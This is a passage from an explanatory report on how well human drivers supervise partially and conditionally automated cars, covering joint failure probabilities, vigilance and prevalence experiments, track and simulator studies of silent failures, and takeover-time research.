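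$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{p}_M\,\bar{p}_H + \operatorname{cov}(p_M, p_H)$$

where $p_M$ and $p_H$ are the machine's and the human's chances of missing a particular case and the bars mark averages over all cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the driving example it is 0.50 percent, more than four times the product of the averages.

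It can also be negative, and designers should hope that it is. A second driver might also miss 3.9 percent of scenes on average, but miss 4.2 percent of those that are easy for the software and only 1.2 percent of the hard ones. The joint miss rate would then fall to 0.06 percent, about a tenth of the rate with the first driver, although both drivers would get the same score in a test without the car.

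Cars and drivers probably find many of the same scenes hard. Darkness and spray degrade both cameras and eyesight, and the stopped car in San Antonio was a hard case for both. Other scenes should be hard for only one of them. A detector trained on upright lorries may miss one lying on its side in daylight, but it is obvious to anyone who is looking. Finding the overall sign of the covariance requires a record of which scenes each of them missed, because the two averages don't determine it.

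People still multiply average miss rates, although this gives the correct joint rate only if the errors are independent. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises tests that judge an AI assistant alone. He imagines a laboratory researcher who notices 80 percent of hazards and an assistant that notices 70 percent, and calculates that both miss only 6 percent. He has a point that an imperfect assistant can be worth having, but with individual miss rates of 20 and 30 percent, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 20 percent, and at 20 percent the assistant adds nothing. Radpour himself calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, for example when people defer to a wrong answer.

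### Which improvements reach the pair?

Strigini and colleagues decided that their equation for separate examination didn't fit their own case. They could not be sure that a specialist who had seen the software's marks still searched the film as if the marks weren't there. They switched to a less restrictive equation that makes no assumption about how the machine affects the person:

$$P(\text{joint failure}) = P(M_f)\,P(H_f \mid M_f) + P(M_s)\,P(H_f \mid M_s)$$

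Here $M_f$ means that the machine failed on a case, $M_s$ means that it succeeded, and $H_f$ means that the human's final decision was wrong. The formula has the same structure as $\lambda m + w$. The first term covers machine errors that the person didn't correct, and the second covers errors the person made when the machine was right.

They filled this in with made-up but realistic numbers, in which 90 percent of the cancers were easy cases and 10 percent were difficult. The joint system missed 18.9 percent of the cancers. Making the software ten times better on the easy cases reduced this only to 18.7 percent, because the specialists did almost as well on those cases when the software had failed. The same improvement on the difficult cases reduced it to 17.1 percent. With these numbers, even perfect software would leave 16.6 percent missed, since specialists sometimes dismiss a feature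 that the software has correctly marked.

Something similar happens in the driving example. If engineers eliminate every miss in easy scenes, the software's average miss rate falls by almost a third, from 2.9 to 2.0 percent, but the joint miss rate falls only from 0.61 to 0.60 percent. If they instead halve the misses in hard scenes, the software's average falls by about the same amount, to 1.9 percent, but the joint rate drops by half, to 0.31 percent. The two versions would have nearly equal published detection scores.

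The mix of cases in a test also affects the result. In the X-ray example, the joint system missed 23.5 percent of cancers in a trial where a fifth of them were difficult, against 18.9 percent in practice, where a tenth were. An analyst can correct for that by reweighting the categories, if they are well chosen. Changes in how people behave are harder to correct for. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers make up less than 1 percent of cases in screening but a far larger share in trials, which may change how specialists read the films. They also warn that their model is good only for small changes, because a large change in how often the machine fails may change how much people rely on it.

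### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk made that dependence the centre of their argument about companies that test self-driving cars on public roads and rely on a safety driver to protect everyone nearby. They argue that such a company should be able to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the testing is acceptably safe. The case has to show that the safety driver is alert and able to respond in time, that the driver will handle failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

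Lowering the software's failure rate can make the last condition harder to meet. Koopman and Osyk divide the range of failure rates into five regions. At one end is a car that tries to leave the road every few seconds, which should not be tested in traffic. Next is a car that fails moderately often. Its supervisor expects trouble within minutes and tends to stay alert, so the main risks are that they become fatigued or can't carry out the right correction.

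In the third region, failures are common enough to be dangerous but too rare to hold the supervisor's attention. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". In the fourth region, the automation fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures, so it can warn even a fairly disengaged person in time. In the fifth, it is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong.

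As its software moves from the second region into the third, a company should train its supervisors harder, check their vigilance more closely, and revisit the safety case as the failure rate falls. Koopman and Osyk think it is a dangerous mistake to relax supervision as the software improves, though companies will be inclined to do so, perhaps by giving safety drivers longer shifts or other jobs.

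They illustrate the argument with two curves, one where supervision holds up well and one where it doesn't. On the worse curve, part of the range is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The data are hypothetical, so the curves show only that a valley is possible if attention falls fast enough. Whether attention falls that fast is an empirical question.

### Data that test the curve

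The most useful numbers come from an experiment that involved no automation. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for a response. For 16 people, hazards appeared in 50 percent of clips in one session and 4 percent in another. For another 32, the rates were 10 and 1 percent. The 57 percent miss rate that the NTSB quoted matches the result in the 1 percent condition.

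| Clips containing a hazard | Hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

People miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. But when the hazard rate fell from 50 to 4 percent, a factor of 12.5, each hazard was only 2.2 times more likely to be missed. When the rate fell from 10 to 1 percent, each hazard was 1.6 times more likely to be missed. Both cases comfortably meet the break-even condition, and the total number of missed hazards fell by a factor of about six in each. There would be no valley if drivers supervised cars the way these people watched clips.

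As hazards in the experiment went from common to rare, the participants became more reluctant to report them, and their false alarms fell from 8.6 percent to 1.4 percent. Their ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes did not change significantly. The experiment probably understates the effect of rarity on drivers. The participants had to answer after every clip, so they were always looking at the screen, while a driver who has come to trust the car may not be looking at all. Even one hazard in every hundred clips is also far more frequent than one failure every 100,000 miles.

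Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the people in the 10 and 1 percent sessions about the effect and asked them to guard against it, but the warning made no significant difference. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip was. When people were told after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 percent of clips as when they appeared in 50 percent.

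Without that feedback, the effect almost disappeared in the original analysis. Participants missed 26.6 percent of hazards when they were rare and 23.6 percent when they were common. Song and Wolfe's reanalysis still found a small effect. Kosovicheva and colleagues note that real drivers get some feedback whenever they realise they needn't have braked. A supervised car may provide a lot of it, since drivers learn that they didn't need to brake every time they move a foot to the pedal and the car stops by itself.

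Most experiments on automation use simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at catching the routine's failures than people with alternating reliability. When monitoring the routine was their only task, people caught its failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability.

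This complicates the curve because it suggests that $m$ depends on how predictable the automation is and what else the person is doing, as well as on how often the automation fails. A Level 2 driver's only official task is to watch the road, which on this evidence they should do well. In practice, many drivers take on a second task, such as looking at the navigation screen, as in San Antonio.

Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also used a simulated aviation display and found more direct support for Koopman and Osyk. Realistically high reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse with experience. People who trusted the system more monitored it less well. These results support the direction of the effect, but the break-even condition depends on its size. Estimating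 that would require measuring misses at several widely spaced failure rates.

The miss probability may also change from hour to hour. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people checking the work of AI coding agents. Users caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank once a correct result had come in between. If drivers are similar, they supervise better for a short while after a scare, and a single average value of $m$ combines short alert periods with long inattentive ones.

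Measuring $m$ directly in a car is also difficult because the measurement changes it. Staging one failure in a 20-minute drive at 60 mph means one failure every 20 miles. That is 5,000 times the rate of the improved software in the example, and drivers know by the second drive that something will go wrong. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a version of this problem, in which researchers need repeated failures for a reliable estimate, but participants become practised in responding if they keep seeing the same few. Waiting for natural failures avoids this but takes too long. At one failure per 10,000 miles and 1 in 1,000 missed, researchers would need about 100 million miles to observe ten misses.

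### Misses against false alarms

The joint failure rate weights all failures equally, which makes it hard to judge a change that reduces one kind of error and increases another. In the clip experiment, for example, people missed more hazards as hazards became rarer but raised fewer false alarms. In a car, some of those false alarms would have been needless emergency stops, and a few would have contributed to $w$.

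Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a method for weighing the two. Their question is whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure, and their answer is whichever has the better expected value. If $p$ is the probability that there really is a failure, $m$ the chance of missing it, $f$ the chance of a false alarm when there is none, and each error has a cost $c$, then a simplified version, which ignores the benefits of correct decisions, gives the expected cost per occasion as

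$$p\,m\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,f\,c_{\text{false}}$$

The analyst calculates the expected loss for the driver and for the machine and picks whichever has the lower one. Suppose a radar return might be a stopped car, and that missing a real one counts as a loss of 100 and braking for nothing as a loss of 1. The automatic brake misses 5 percent of stopped cars and brakes for 1 percent of harmless returns. The driver misses 20 percent and brakes for 0.1 percent. If 1 return in 1,000 is a real stopped car, the expected loss per return is 0.015 for the brake and 0.021 for the driver, so the brake should respond. If only 1 in 10,000 is real, the expected loss is 0.010 for the brake and 0.003 for the driver, so the driver should respond, despite missing four times as many stopped cars.

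The better responder changes at about 1 in 1,700. These numbers are invented, but the logic resembles that of Ford's cruise control, which ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. Leaving stopped cars to the driver makes sense only if the driver's miss rate stays near 20 percent. If supervising the automation raises it to 90 percent, the driver's cost at 1 in 10,000 triples to 0.010, about the same as the car's.

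Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the probability of failure and the costs as independent of who responds. That is fair for the road, since stopped cars don't become more common when a machine is monitoring it. The driver's miss and false alarm rates are less reliable inputs, because they depend on how the work is divided. The method also treats the person and the machine as alternatives, whereas in a Level 2 car both can respond. If either can brake, the pair misses fewer stopped cars than the better of the two alone, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both.

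People sometimes rely on a machine too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a general finding about diagnostic aids, which offer a judgement that a person can accept or reject. As the aids become more reliable, people depend on them more, but by less than the reliability warrants, so the person and aid together fall further short of what they could achieve. This looks like the opposite of complacency, and the difference may lie in what happens when the person does nothing. An aid's advice has no effect until someone accepts it, whereas a car that steers itself carries on until someone stops it, so a busy or lazy user would tend to ignore good advice from the aid but let the car continue when they should intervene.

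### Getting out of the valley

A carmaker can reply that this is an argument for better software, since enough improvement would get the car past the valley. Koopman and Osyk agree, and this must be true because the driver's miss probability cannot exceed 1. The important questions are how much the software must improve first and what happens to other road users in the meantime.

Automation that needs nothing from the driver has to be as safe as a human driver. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a benchmark of $10^{-8}$ failures per mile for the average human driver, or one per 100 million miles, and an engineering goal a hundred times stricter. If every mile were an independent trial, a company would need about 300 million miles without a single such failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its software meets the benchmark. A thousand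 cars driving 100,000 miles a year each would take three years. The miles may not be independent, because the same cars meet the same roads and the same weather. If the driver could be trusted to catch half of the failures, the software could fail twice as often, but that is still only once per 50 million miles, so the distance needed would still be long.

Warnings offer a nearer exit, and they are what distinguishes Koopman and Osyk's fourth region. Suppose the car detects a share $d$ of its failures early enough to alert the driver. The overall miss probability is then

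$$m = d\,m_{\text{warned}} + (1-d)\,m_{\text{silent}}$$

Suppose a car warns the driver of 95 percent of its failures, and the driver misses 1 percent of those but half of the rest. The driver then misses about 3.5 percent of all failures, compared with 50 percent if the car gave no warnings. Nearly three-quarters of the misses come from the 5 percent of failures without a warning, so reducing misses further depends mostly on the car detecting more of its own failures.

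The driver's attention may also stop declining at some point. Strigini and colleagues make a related point about X-ray software, whose misses are so rare that specialists may never notice if they become rarer still. At 13,000 miles a year, a driver can't tell software that fails once in 100,000 miles from software that fails once in a million, because either way most years pass without a failure. If experience of failures is what shapes attention, $m$ should level off around there, and the pair's failure rate would then fall in proportion to the software's. But Bailey's participants were still getting worse with experience, and drivers also learn about their cars from advertisements and friends.

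Even on a favourable curve, the software has to cross the valley on public roads, with people supervising it. A company running a test fleet can at least train its safety drivers, shorten their shifts and monitor them. Koopman and Osyk suggest that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable partial automation in cars sold to the public, whose owners don't get that training or work limited shifts.

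## How well do drivers supervise a car that steers itself?

Researchers study how well ordinary owners supervise a Level 2 car in three ways. In a naturalistic study, they record people on public roads, in their own or borrowed cars, with the automation on and off. On a test track, they let people use a car that steers itself and then stage something it can't handle. In a simulator, they can stage failures repeatedly without putting anyone in danger.

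Recordings from public roads show where drivers look and what they do with their hands, but contain very few serious failures. Staged failures come closer to measuring $m$, the chance that the driver doesn't correct a failure, but the drivers are volunteers who know they are in an experiment.

### On public roads

In its report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB cites four studies that compared partial automation with manual driving on real roads. In four-week field trials that Reagan and colleagues published in 2021 and 2025, drivers used their phones and other devices more while the automation was on. Gaspar and Carney in 2019 and Morando and colleagues in 2021 found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road both lasted longer with the automation on.

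The longest glances are the more worrying result, because a driver who looks away for a second at a time will still see most of what develops ahead, but may miss it entirely during a single six-second glance.

Drivers also scan the road differently when their hands are off the wheel. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* lists earlier findings that they spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road, and look less often at the places where hazards tend to appear.

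The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as a wandering mind, from deliberate misuse, such as texting. In its clearest case of misuse, a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while the car steered. Cameras can often catch that kind of misuse but are much less likely to catch a wandering mind, because the driver's eyes may stay on the road.

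In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver describes listening to music or taking a call and forgetting to nudge the steering wheel, which the car uses to check that the driver's hands are on it. The car beeped and then switched the automation off. Another driver found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without turning Autopilot off by accident.

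Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta and found that they followed the safety instructions inconsistently. They also cite earlier work with Tesla users in which some drivers watched the road like passengers and, in extreme cases, slept. The interviews can't show how common these behaviours are. The researchers recruited mostly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the sample probably over-represents keen and careful drivers.

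A driver who looks away more often may still be supervising well. Drivers choose when to look away, and the NTSB cites interviews suggesting that they disengage from driving where they think the risk is low. If they judge the risk well, the longer glances add little risk. The San Antonio crash happened on the kind of road where drivers misjudge it.

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT drew a more reassuring conclusion in 2019. They put cameras and recorders in 21 Teslas, collected more than 100,000 miles of driving on Autopilot, and examined the moments when Autopilot disengaged. Drivers had to take over in a tricky situation about once every nine miles. The team concluded that the drivers stayed functionally vigilant, meaning that they noticed what they needed to even if they didn't watch the road continuously.

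The sample was a small group of early Tesla owners who had agreed to let researchers film them. The method is also more likely to find successes than failures because, like a test fleet's disengagement rate, it leaves out hazards that the driver overlooked without consequence.

The tricky situations were also frequent, which limits what we can conclude from the result. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, so someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would cover about 4,300 of them on Autopilot. At one tricky situation every nine miles, that comes to nearly 500 a year, or more than one a day. This is Koopman and Osyk's second region, where the software errs often enough to keep its supervisor alert. The MIT study is good evidence that people can supervise software that needs them every day, but we can learn little from it about how well they would supervise software that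 needs them once a year.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments that Volvo's safety researchers ran with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments that give the main result, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

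*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses data from those 76 drivers and describes the set-up in more detail. The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 on a rural-style track near Gothenburg, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation by controlling the car, so the automation made no mistakes for half an hour. A test leader beside the safety driver watched the participant on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road.

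The obstacle came into view as the participant's car passed over a crest, about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The lead car hid it again at about 8 seconds, then swerved out of the way at about 3 seconds, or 60 metres. The participant's car neither braked nor issued a warning. The obstacle was a car-shaped balloon for 30 drivers and a garbage bag for the other 46.

Three seconds is short but workable. A driver at 70 km/h who reacts within 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 56 metres to stop, and steering around the object takes less distance.

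The drivers also knew that they might have to act. Sixteen had read instructions, and the other 60 had been told in classroom training that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Even so, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to respond. About three-quarters said they hadn't realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

Pipkorn and colleagues timed each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, steering and braking. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Drivers showed surprise sooner at the stationary car than at the garbage bag, but they didn't steer sooner.

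The researchers required 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and reminded them if they let go for 5 seconds. The rule made no difference to how quickly drivers responded, and crash rates were similar with and without it. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

Drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, and only those who reported high trust crashed. However, they gave these ratings afterward, and a driver who has just hit something without braking has a reason to say they trusted the car. The high ratings from drivers who crashed are still consistent with how slowly they reacted.

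Mikael Ljung Aust, one of the Volvo researchers, gives the same counts of 21 crashes and 55 avoided crashes in his slides, *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (2020). In one passage, Pipkorn and colleagues round the crash rate up to a third. With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate is about 19 to 39 percent.

Pipkorn and colleagues reserve the term "silent failure" for a system that isn't working as intended. They wouldn't use it here, because missing a stationary object was a limitation the drivers had heard about. The driver faces the same problem either way, because the car gives no sign that it has missed something.

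### What a camera can learn from gaze

These results show a limit to what a driver monitoring system can achieve by tracking eyes. A better timer and camera could fix the monitoring faults that the BlueCruise crashes exposed. On the Volvo track, though, even a perfect camera would have shown the driver looking at the obstacle, but the driver did not understand that the car would not stop. Victor and colleagues describe this understanding as the cognitive part of engagement.

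Gaze may still help to identify drivers at risk before anything happens. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an analysis by Tivesten and others of how the drivers had behaved during the preceding half-hour. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road ahead too little, stared too fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to the attention reminders. The first pattern was the most common, and 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked ahead too little.

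Counting only the seconds a driver's eyes are on the road would therefore miss some of the drivers at risk and rate the fixed starers as the most attentive people in the study. The response to a reminder looks more useful because it tests whether the driver is ready to act. But the summary doesn't include how many of the drivers who avoided the obstacle showed the same patterns, so readers can't estimate how many false alarms a monitor based on them would raise.

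Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. The researchers concluded that carmakers should either design automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they are in charge and the car is only assisting.

### The same surprise without automation

The Volvo experiments don't show whether people driving by hand would have hit the same objects. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a similar test by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute that included a group driving by hand. Thirty-nine people with no experience of driver assistance drove a Tesla Model 3 around a 1.6 km track behind another car for about 30 minutes. Twenty used Autopilot, and 19 drove by hand. At the end,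 the lead car swerved away from a crash target that an experimenter had kept in a tent beside the track until the last lap.

| | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target | 3 | 0 |
| Came within 1 second of hitting it | About half | None |
| Average closest approach | 1.3 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Observer rated the response dangerous | 20% | 0% |

The gap between the two groups in minimum time to collision, the shortest time left before impact if nothing changes, is large and statistically significant. The difference in collisions isn't significant. Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079 from a test that is unreliable with so few collisions, and an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.23. Zero collisions among 19 drivers is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 15 percent.

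Some of the 2.5-second difference between the groups could come from following distance rather than attention. The experimenters preset Autopilot to its closest following distance, and nobody changed it, while the manual drivers chose their own gap. A larger gap gives a driver more time once the target appears. This part of the difference would still be an effect of using the automation, but a longer following distance would fix it without making anyone more attentive.

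The Tesla's collision warning and emergency braking were active, unlike the Volvo's. That may partly explain why 15 percent of Autopilot drivers crashed, compared with 28 percent of drivers in the Volvo test, although the two tests also differed in speed and participants.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports the comparison with manual driving. Drivers faced hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road. With the automation on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision, whereas most people driving by hand responded before they had to. Automation also seemed to affect how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian who never stepped out, but the paper reports this isolated result as a possible false positive. As on the Volvo track, the clearer effect of automation was on when people acted.

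### When the car steers at a motorcycle

In a simulator, researchers can change the design of the automation and see whether drivers catch its errors sooner. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel how the automation is steering. With traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes the wheel hard enough to take over, and it resumes after the driver has eased off for more than a second.

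Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and drove a two-lane rural road nine times, once by hand and then four times with each kind of steering in random order. Each drive took less than two minutes. The car held 50 km/h, the pedals did nothing, and the driver had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. At some point in every automated drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle and would have hit it if the driver had done nothing.

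Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with shared control, a large effect. They also had more time left before a collision, by a more modest 0.35 standard deviations, and never had to push the wheel as hard. This is probably because their hands were already on the wheel as it moved in the wrong direction, so they could feel the error as well as see it.

Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues identified the driver's response. They used the onset of a conflict between the two steering forces for shared control and the shift of authority to the driver for traded control. The longer time to collision doesn't depend on these definitions, so the advantage for shared control is probably real but smaller than it appears from the reaction times.

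After each drive, participants also rated how in control they had felt. George and colleagues expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but found the opposite. Shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings, which doesn't fit the explanation that people who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. Whatever the reason, a carmaker can't establish that drivers are supervising well by asking whether they feel in control.

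### Showing the driver what the car has missed

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to help drivers notice silent failures by projecting information from the car onto their view of the road. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw a green line along the car's planned path, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. When the car missed a hazard, no alarm sounded, but the hazard had no box or the green line ran straight through it.

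Forty-eight drivers took part, 12 with each display, and half of each group drove at night. Each driver faced six silent failures on a city route. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

Wang and colleagues tabulate outcomes for 218 events, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 and did not in 32, or about 15 percent. On average they took over 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At night they were less likely to take over, and when they did, it was about 0.6 seconds later. When the hazard was in plain view, they took over with about a second more to spare.

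Wang and colleagues found that the displays had no direct effect on whether drivers took over, only an indirect link through drivers' awareness of the situation. They estimated that drivers with any of the displays rated their awareness higher than the control group did, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, and someone who has just caught the car's mistake will naturally feel that they were aware, so taking over successfully could partly explain the higher ratings.

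Drivers who saw the planned path, with or without the boxes, trusted the system more than the control group did, even though it failed every few minutes. On the Volvo track, the only drivers who crashed were ones with high trust. A display that raises trust without directly improving takeovers may therefore be a poor choice, but carmakers who want to reassure their customers have a reason to use it. Boxes alone are the more promising design because they raised awareness without significantly raising trust. The display experiment had 12 drivers per group, so it could detect only large effects.

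A driver who braked too late to avoid the hazard would also have counted as a success in this experiment. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond a tenth of its travel, then skipped ahead as though the driver had avoided the hazard.

### How far the staged failures carry over

The experiments differ greatly in how often the automation failed, and all of them made it fail far more often than a good Level 2 system would.

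| Study | Drivers using automation | Failures per driver | Driving per failure | No effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, track | 76 | 1 | 30 minutes | 28% |
| Wiggerich, track | 20 | 1 | 30 minutes | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, simulator | 48 | 6 | About 5 minutes | 15% |
| George and colleagues, simulator | 24 | 8 | Under 2 minutes | Measured reaction times |

The percentages can't be compared directly because the studies used different hazards and different criteria for a response. The simulator drivers also had the most warning. Wang and colleagues gave everyone a practice failure first, and George and colleagues told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. These results can show that one display or steering design works better than another under those conditions, but they probably understate how often a relaxed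 owner would miss a failure.

The track experiments kept the failure a surprise, so each driver provided only one observation. This makes small miss rates nearly impossible to measure. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 drivers in each group to distinguish a design whose drivers miss 1 percent of failures from one whose drivers miss 2 percent.

The track results may overstate or understate how well drivers supervise the car, and it isn't clear which. A participant with a researcher in the car may watch the road more carefully than usual, but may also assume that the researchers would never let the car hit anything, and so wait a moment too long to intervene. Half an hour is enough to build some trust, but an owner has months to become complacent, or to learn from small errors what the car can't do. Wiggerich's participants had never used driver assistance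 before.

The Volvo researchers measured the 28 percent miss rate for one kind of failure, a stationary object that appears with 3 seconds to go. If that rate applied to every kind of failure, software that fails once per 100,000 miles would produce a joint failure about every 360,000 miles, which is worse than the driver who crashes once in 500,000 miles unaided. But drivers have more time to react when the car drifts slowly towards the edge of its lane, and less when it swerves suddenly. An overall value of $m$ would need a miss rate for each kind of failure, weighted by how often that kind occurs on the road.

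## How is the handover between car and driver tested?

The drivers on the Volvo track had to work out for themselves that the car wasn't going to stop. A Level 3 car is supposed to alert its driver with a takeover request. Researchers test the handover by timing it and measuring how well the person drives in the seconds afterward.

### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose a woman is reading a newspaper in a Level 3 car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) when a chime sounds. She has to notice it and realise what it means, look up at the road, drop the newspaper, and get her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She also has to understand the scene, including what is in the next lane and why the car is handing back control. Then she decides whether to brake, steer or hold the lane, and acts. She may need several more seconds to settle the car at a sensible speed and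 distance from other traffic.

The steps of taking over overlap, and a driver's hands can be on the wheel well before she understands the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and cite findings that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. They therefore define takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Studies usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 percent of its travel.

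Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Researchers judge it by whether the car hits anything, how hard it brakes or swerves, how far it strays from its lane, and how close it comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues count 38 such indicators and find no agreed standard, so two studies can rank the same takeover differently. A driver who brakes violently may score well for staying far from the obstacle, even with a lorry close behind.

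A fast takeover can be a bad one because the driver may act before understanding the situation. The time budget is the time between the car's request to take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. A review by Liang and colleagues includes an experiment in which drivers at 120 km/h took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. However, the review links tight budgets to overreaction and poorer driving. A carmaker that chose its warning sound by takeover time alone might pick one that startles drivers into jerking the wheel.

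According to the meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each extra second of time budget lengthens the takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which leaves the driver another 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to look around and act.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so many of them were probably in no hurry.

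Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which separates the effect of one factor from differences between laboratories.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
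| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Putting down a phone takes much longer than looking up from a fixed screen, which is an argument for letting people watch films on the car's own display rather than a tablet. The results are harder to apply because many experiments ask each person to take over several times, so their averages partly describe people who have just practised. That may be realistic for a handover at the end of a motorway, which a commuter meets every day, but probably isn't for one caused by a sensor fault.

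Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second mean with a mean of 1.14 seconds, which they calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But the drivers in those takeovers were probably alert employees testing prototypes, so the gap may be due as much to the drivers as to the simulators.

Most of this research tests drivers in emergencies, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested ordinary handovers with no time pressure. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). They either monitored the car or read a newspaper until it prompted them to take over. The readers were slower to take over, and their times varied more. Takeover times across the experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

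A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over when nothing is urgent might do it in five if a crash were coming, so these times reflect how long people take at their own pace more than how fast they can be. But planned handovers are likely to be the most common kind, and drivers would often not be ready if the car allowed 7 seconds for one.

### Why the slow drivers matter most

At 30 metres per second, a car covers 90 metres in 3 seconds, 210 metres in 7 and 300 metres in 10. The table shows how hard the driver must brake to stop in time if the car requests a takeover because of an obstacle and holds its speed until the driver brakes. Hard braking on a dry road is about 8 m/s².

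| Driver takes over after | Distance covered | Braking needed, 7-second budget | Braking needed, 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m | 3.8 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 7 s | 210 m | Already at the obstacle | 5.0 m/s² |
| 10 s | 300 m | Already at the obstacle | At the obstacle |

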